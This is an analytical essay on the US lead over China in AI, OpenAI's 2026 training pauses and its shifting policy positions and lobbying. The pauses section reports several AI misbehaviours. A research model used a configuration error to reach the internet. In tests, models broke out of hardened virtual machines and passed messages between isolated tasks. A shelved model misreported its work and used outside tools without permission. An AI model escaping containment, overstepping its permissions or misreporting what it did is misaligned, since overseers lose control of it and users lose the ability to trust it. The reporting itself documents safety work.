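A US lead in AI won't last long if someone can copy a model's weights onto a hard drive. The United States held a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely based on an American design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had passed the design to the Soviets. Historians usually estimate that spying saved them a year or two. The Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a thief who has a model's weights needs only chips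 to run them.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights in "Securing AI Model Weights" (2024), from bribing staff to breaking into the building. They described five levels of security, with the highest needed against a top-priority operation by the most capable states. In the October interview, Altman criticised export controls, saying that officials still thought of AI chips as if they were centrifuges for enriching uranium, although a developer could train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a fibre-optic cable. The ease of moving weights would also make a US lead harder to keep.

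Developers can improve their security, but this also takes time. According to Landymore, when Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, Amodei gave two main reasons, better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. Anthropic was giving up some of its competitive position to protect the rest from theft. China would also gain less from a stolen model than an American laboratory could from its own, because China is short of the chips it would need to serve the model to hundreds of millions of users or to run enough copies to speed up research as much.

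Distillation is harder to stop, and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Anyone who copies in these ways is still some months behind, so copying shortens a lead but doesn't end it.

### If nobody controls it

Misaligned AI would endanger everyone, whichever country built it, so a lead reduces that danger only if the leader is more careful than its rival would have been. A lead does harm if the leader reaches dangerous systems sooner and is no better prepared for them.

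"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a fictional account of a race between the US and China to build advanced AI. In early 2027, China steals the weights of an advanced American model. Later that year, the leading American company finds signs that its newest system is misaligned, with China about two months behind. In one ending, the company keeps using the system because it is afraid of losing, and humanity dies. In the other, it slows down after the US government has brought American computing power under its control to protect the lead. The outcome depends on a choice made in the leading country, though the scenario is fiction and not evidence of what would happen.

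Its main writers have since turned to a different remedy. In July 2026 their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, proposed slowing research to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If every country slowed down, none would need a lead to be cautious, but the plan fails if one important country refuses.

Pachocki's argument that the world will need powerful AI for defence partly answers the objection. It is a good reason for a careful developer to stay near the front, but it assumes that the developer can align its own systems first. In a passage from his September essay, reproduced in Willison (2026), Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

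### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, one leading developer, slowed its work twice in the second half of 2026. Arguments about what a leader would do with extra time can now be compared with what OpenAI did.

The first slowdown followed the breach of Hugging Face in July. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also stopped its frontier models from running in research experiments where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed those experiments one by one. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). At a briefing, Pachocki called for tools to coordinate such pauses "across labs and across countries".

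Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. The pause became public around 25 September. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

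OpenAI announced four weeks later that it was ending the pause. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack a training environment cut off from the internet. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), to reach the internet by new routes, and to pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. The pause therefore let OpenAI find these holes before its next large training run.

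#### The model that stayed on the shelf

During the pause OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI told Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

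This is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay when its tests go badly, even with close competitors. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will slow down AI progress, because the company planned to move on to safer models that it expected to be even more capable. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem. Altman pointed out in October that such a model could read his private email and all his work documents, and that he would not give it to users unless he could trust it to stay within bounds. Businesses would also be unlikely to pay for an assistant that misreports its own work.

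### Who was OpenAI afraid of losing to?

Constantin quotes Altman and Brockman on the "real competitive cost" of the September pause. The phrase could refer to competitors in any country, but the circumstances suggest American ones.

If every American developer had stopped for four weeks, a Chinese rival four to eight months behind and moving at its usual speed would have closed between an eighth and a quarter of the gap. In the October interview, which appeared before OpenAI resumed training, Altman said that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best internal model. He can't have seen the Chinese models, but his claim suggests that he did not expect a month's delay to let China win.

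Anthropic and Google were much closer. In August, as OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. A month's delay matters a great deal because customers can quickly switch to a rival's model.

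OpenAI's lead is also different from the country's. OpenAI gave up some of its own position when it paused, but as long as Anthropic and Google kept training, the United States lost no ground to China. The national lead depends on whichever American developer is ahead at the time, so using it to allow more caution would require all the leading American developers to slow down together.

The race model supports the same conclusion. Suppose the leader has a Chinese rival seven months behind, with an enmity of 1, and an American rival one month behind, with an enmity of *e*. With only the Chinese rival, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.7. With the American rival, it could maintain only 0.1/*e*, which is lower than 0.7 unless *e* is below about 0.14. So unless American laboratories hardly mind losing to one another, the nearest American competitor limits the leader's caution, and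 a longer lead over China would not increase it.

Amodei's common laws and OpenAI's shared rules are both attempts to solve this, but they have been slow to arrive. In October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted a "reality check" about getting all the frontier developers to agree. The federal government could require them to, but its leaders have argued against slowing down. Bessent's reason was that China won't pause. In September, days after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that its critics wanted to stop it "because we're leading China by a lot", Condon reports. If leaders treat both a narrow lead and a wide lead as reasons to continue, widening it will not produce a pause.

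The pauses of 2026 count against the idea that a developer needs a comfortable lead before it can be cautious at all, since OpenAI paused twice with strong rivals close by. But the pauses were short, and they followed public embarrassments, when carrying on as before would also have been damaging. None of this refutes Aschenbrenner, who was writing about a pause of months at a later and more dangerous stage.

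As well as arguing that a US lead makes AI safer, OpenAI has begun to argue that safety supports the lead. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that being ahead technically would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to adopt it, and called strong safeguards part of the infrastructure for "lasting American leadership". Altman said much the same that month. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he expected the new focus on safety to have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. This argument is plausible for a lead in adoption, since hospitals and governments prefer suppliers they trust, but less plausible for a lead in capability, which depends on training.

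### How long would a lead last?

Suppose that all the leading American developers did agree to pause. Let *L* be their lead in months, *P* the length of the pause, and *v* the rival's speed, measured in months of progress at the usual pace for each month that passes. The lead that remains is

*L* − *vP*,

and the rival draws level after *L*/*v* months. With a lead of seven months and a pause of three:

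| Rival's speed (*v*) | What might explain it | Lead after three months | Pause that uses up the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The rival had relied on copying American models and has no new ones to copy | 5.5 months | 14 months |
| 1 | The rival keeps up the usual pace | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1.5 | The rival catches up on methods the leader has already published | 2.5 months | 4.7 months |
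| 5 | AI does much of the rival's research | None; the rival is 8 months ahead | 1.4 months |

A rival's speed matters as much as the size of the US lead, and that speed can change during the pause. The rival may move quickly at first, while it works through what Americans have already published, and then slow down when it has to make its own discoveries. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, as some analysts believe, the US could pause for longer than the current gap suggests before losing its lead.

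The last row is the difficult case. OpenAI's safety framework treats a sustained fivefold speed-up in AI development as a sign of critical danger. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead at around this stage, because alignment mistakes would be hardest to undo then. But a lead also disappears fastest at this stage if the rival has reached it too. If every leading American developer paused for six weeks while a Chinese rival was already moving five times as fast as usual, the pause would use up almost the entire seven-month lead.

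## Is the framing a safety argument or a commercial one?

OpenAI wants light regulation, text to train on, electricity and foreign customers, and its policy papers have presented each of these as a way to stay ahead of China. Critics therefore suspect that the contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI is mainly a commercial argument.

### The charge of self-interest

In *OpenAI #11*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House was commercially motivated. He read it as a request for immunity from state and federal rules, a ban on a Chinese competitor and free use of other people's work, and called much of the rest "corporate jingoistic propaganda". He pointed out that every industry would like to tell the government that rules help its competitors. He overstated the first request, since OpenAI's Lehane had asked for relief from only some liability.

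His argument about copyright was stronger. He thought OpenAI's legal position on fair use was defensible, though he preferred compulsory licences like those for music on the radio. But he called it absurd to claim that America would lose the race without fair use, because a model's performance depends on its training data through a power law, in which each extra portion of data helps less than the one before. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind estimated that the part of a model's prediction error that depends on the amount of data, *D*, shrinks in proportion to *D* to the power −0.28. On that estimate, losing a fifth of the data would raise this part of the error by about 6%. Books and journalism may be worth more than average text, so the true effect could be larger, but it would have to be enormously larger to decide a race.

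Lehane had also asked the government to digitise and release more of its data. Mowshowitz liked the idea, but noted that it would give American companies no advantage if Chinese developers could use the same data.

The charge can hold even if some of OpenAI's requests are good, and Mowshowitz supported one of them, faster approval of power lines. It rests on the fact that OpenAI has seldom invoked competition with China to ask for anything that would hurt its own business much. Strict chip controls on China, for example, do little harm to a company that sells no chips and already blocks Chinese users. OpenAI also wanted lighter rules before it began to emphasize competition with China. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Mother Jones (2026)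 quotes a New Yorker investigation which found that while Altman "publicly welcomed regulation, he quietly lobbied against it".

### Can a company profit from what it believes?

OpenAI could benefit commercially from this framing and still believe it. If its leaders sincerely think that an authoritarian lead in AI would be a disaster, and that their company is one of the few able to prevent it, they would ask for power plants, data and customers, just as they would if they only wanted profit. Mowshowitz himself credits John Pressman, another commentator, with the best defence of the submission, which is that the Trump administration had asked how America could get ahead in AI and stay there, so a company answering that question would naturally write about winning.

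The defence is effective against the accusation of bad faith. It is less effective for claims that OpenAI made without figures, such as how much state laws would slow American developers. Readers have to take those claims partly on trust, and OpenAI's financial stake is a reason to trust them less.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about how OpenAI would behave when a policy might cost it something.

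| | If the argument is mainly commercial | If OpenAI means it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding safety rules | Oppose them until they look unavoidable, then ask for mild ones | Support them wherever they don't threaten the US lead |
| Changes of position | Follow political pressure | Follow what AI systems can do |
| Policies that help the country but cost OpenAI | Avoid them | Accept at least some |

### California's bill and the federal alternative

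Less than four weeks after Altman's op-ed, OpenAI cited it in a letter opposing a safety bill. California's SB 1047 would have required extra safety checks for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024. The letter, which Jason Kwon signed, argued that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China".

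Kwon also argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that states would compete with Washington for the few people who understood them. He warned that developers might leave California. These are arguments about who should regulate, and Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and a new state board, but not to the safety duties themselves.

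DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a letter complaining that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once an actual law was proposed. Anthropic, which faced the same Chinese competitors, wrote to Governor Newsom on the same day as OpenAI, saying that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

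If OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 only because it preferred federal rules, we would expect it to ask for strong federal rules next. It did endorse a bill to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. But in March 2025, less than seven months after Kwon's letter, Lehane asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier security in return for a voluntary scheme. This part of the record best fits the commercial explanation, because OpenAI had gone from arguing that regulation should be federal to arguing for very little of it.

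### The blueprint of June 2026

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, dated 2 June 2026, reversed several of those positions. OpenAI now wanted Congress to impose duties on frontier developers, who would have to:

- test their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, then put safeguards in place and explain any risk that remained;
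- publish their safety frameworks and a report on how they had applied them;
- pay an independent auditor every year to check compliance;
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models;
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
- refrain from punishing employees who raise credible concerns.

Companies that broke the rules would face enforceable consequences, and the law should not give them "blanket safe harbors" from liability. In March 2025, protection from liability had been one of the rewards for taking part.

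CAISI, the federal testing centre, would become a permanent institution with its own funding and access to classified computers. Once it had the staff and expertise, developers would have to put the most capable models through its tests before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't stop a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. CAISI-certified assessors would also periodically check progress towards recursive self-improvement and the models that companies used only internally, which pre-release tests would miss.

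In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still legislate on children's safety, electricity and education.

Competition with China plays a smaller part in the blueprint than in the 2025 submission. OpenAI asked for stronger export controls and called leadership in computing power "a frontier safety strategy", but did not explain how a lead in chips makes models safer. It also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. That would probably exclude some Chinese models and help OpenAI sell to the government. But it is a fairer rule than the bans Lehane proposed in 2025, because developers from either country could in principle meet it or fail to.

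#### What readers found missing

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed each provision of the blueprint to see what it would take to implement it. It found that many of the duties depended on things that did not yet exist, including an agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control and a body of certified assessors. OpenAI left "severe risk" undefined, although the testing, whistleblower and liability rules all relied on the term. "Critical safety incident" could cause similar trouble. The institute noted that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which attacks companies had to report.

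The institute worried most that state rules would disappear before federal ones worked, because Congress can override state laws with a single sentence of legislation, while a capable testing agency takes years to build. OpenAI's text places preemption after the federal framework is "in place", which could mean that a statute has been enacted or that an agency is able to do its job. If it means only that a statute has been enacted, there might be several years without effective rules.

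The test before release would also depend on CAISI's staffing, since an overworked agency would miss its deadlines and developers could then release their models. The institute suggested that government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry, since they would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover. It contrasted the blueprint with a framework that Anthropic published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

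Mowshowitz was much kinder to this document than to the one from 2025. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he wrote that it exceeded expectations and might be the minimum deal worth considering if the details were good. He worried that fines in the millions would mean nothing to such companies, that the federal government might enforce the law selectively or not at all, and that Congress would further weaken provisions the states had already weakened. A broad preemption clause could then stop states from passing stronger laws, and Congress might never return to the subject. He also quoted Dean Ball, who thought the proposal reasonable and liked having a civilian agency do the testing, because that made it less likely to turn into a licensing regime.

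Either safety or commercial motives could explain the blueprint. By June 2026, the Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws, California and New York had safety laws, and Illinois was about to have one. A federal law based on theirs would add modest costs for OpenAI and protect it from stricter state laws, so a company that cared only about profit might well have proposed it. That company would have had less reason to volunteer for outside checks on its internal models or to give up the liability protection it had sought.

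### The turn to mandatory rules

OpenAI's support for state laws still had limits that summer. It called its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress then adopts for the whole country. On 15 July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois but warned other states against "policy creep". He argued that a patchwork of rules would slow work on a "global democratic AI stack" and so keep defenders from getting the tools they needed. OpenAI was again using the contrast with authoritarian AI to argue that states should go no further.

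Eight weeks later he was asking for more. On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models could do and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills that were on their way to Newsom:

- SB 813, a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405, on the registration and independence of AI auditors.
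- SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots for children and teenagers and would require age checks, audits and parental controls.
- AB 1864, under which companies that make synthetic DNA would have to follow federal screening standards.

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. His explanation is plausible, because GPT-6 Astra had just reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and a company motivated by safety would be expected to reconsider at that point. But OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, politicians were angry, and an election was two months away, so a company responding only to pressure would have changed its position at about the same time.

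One of Lehane's proposals is harder to attribute to self-interest. It would have required developers to notify an organisation promptly in writing if a model under development bypassed the organisation's security without authorisation and accessed, altered or destroyed protected material. OpenAI had just had such an incident and was discovering more, so the requirement would have applied to it sooner than to most of its competitors.

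By September OpenAI had changed its view of what would serve American leadership. It was now citing that goal as a reason for safeguards, whereas in 2024 it had cited it as a reason to oppose a safety bill.

### Brockman's super PAC

OpenAI's political record includes its president's own political spending as well as its published positions. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million in initial funding and aimed to help politicians friendly to the AI industry and oppose those who would hold it back. The network promised to fight policies that would let China gain the upper hand in AI. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being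 consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the network and an affiliated group then ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. It also cites Taylor Lorenz's earlier reporting on a campaign, linked to the network, that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The network spent $8.2 million against him, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Public First, a rival network that Anthropic backs, supported politicians who wanted regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, says the two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. He lost the primary in June, the same month that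 OpenAI's blueprint presented the RAISE Act as a model for Congress.

OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC, that Brockman and his wife Anna had donated in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, called OpenAI's account of its role "outright lies" and noted that the Brockmans' $25 million was about a third of what the network had raised.

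There is no proof that OpenAI paid for or directed the campaign, but its chief lobbyist, Lehane, helped to start it, and it pushed for the preemption that OpenAI was also seeking. OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane advised on setting up the network but says he has no current role in it. The head of the network's advocacy arm told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. The network denied this, and he may have meant OpenAI's president rather than the company.

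#### Opposition from the staff

Many OpenAI employees disliked the campaign. Transformer reports that staff pressed Lehane about the super PAC and other political decisions at a tense meeting in May. They had also objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a stronger one, SB 315, on which its blueprint is partly based. This suggests that staff pressure influenced the new policy, along with any change of heart among OpenAI's leaders.

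In July, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules and was set up partly to counter Brockman's side.

The Brockmans had promised $50 million (Yildirim (2026), *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second half, calling it "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026) used internal messages to describe the pressure on him in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter.

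#### Altman's remarks in October

Altman distanced himself from the campaign in an interview with Politico published on 5 October. According to the Russian translation in ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he said the industry's spending on the midterm elections was plainly not working and would not improve the public's opinion of AI. He wanted the industry to deal with the problems that worried the public. He also said companies should have some form of liability when their models carry out cyberattacks on their own.

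Altman still wanted lighter rules than Anthropic did. According to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the world should tolerate some harm in return for AI's benefits and for people's freedom to make their own choices, a reason unrelated to China. He made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would cover only frontier models.

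The remark suggests a motive that the argument over sincerity tends to miss. Altman may favour light regulation because he values users' freedom, in which case he would favour it even if China had no AI industry. That belief is consistent with OpenAI's commercial interests but distinct from them. OpenAI could therefore be sincere about its policies while exaggerating how much they have to do with China.

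### One premise, several policies

Other American developers share OpenAI's view of the competition but disagree about how to respond. Two days before Altman's op-ed, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that closing American models to keep them from China would not work and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. He concluded that companies should publish their models' weights, whereas Altman concluded that they should guard them.

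Anthropic and OpenAI both answered the same White House request in March 2025, and both wanted America to stay ahead of China. OpenAI proposed abolishing the caps on chips for most countries, while Anthropic wanted tighter limits, including a lower cap on the chips that middle-tier buyers could import without a licence. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that June, and he was still pressing for tougher chip controls when The Next Web compared the two companies in July 2026.

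These positions tend to suit the companies that hold them. Meta was giving its models away, and OpenAI was two months from launching a programme of data centres abroad. Anthropic sold neither chips nor open models, so controls on both did little harm to its business. David Sacks accused it in 2025 of stirring up fear to get rules that would favour it. If self-interest discredits OpenAI's use of the China argument, it also counts against the stricter versions.

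A company that defends a particular policy on the premise that China must not lead in AI needs further estimates, such as how many months a safety law would delay American developers, how many chips would leak through Malaysia or the Gulf, and how many buyers would really turn to Huawei. OpenAI and its competitors have seldom published such figures. Commercial interest can influence the argument most easily through these estimates, because a company can sincerely believe the premise about China and still choose the estimates that suit it.
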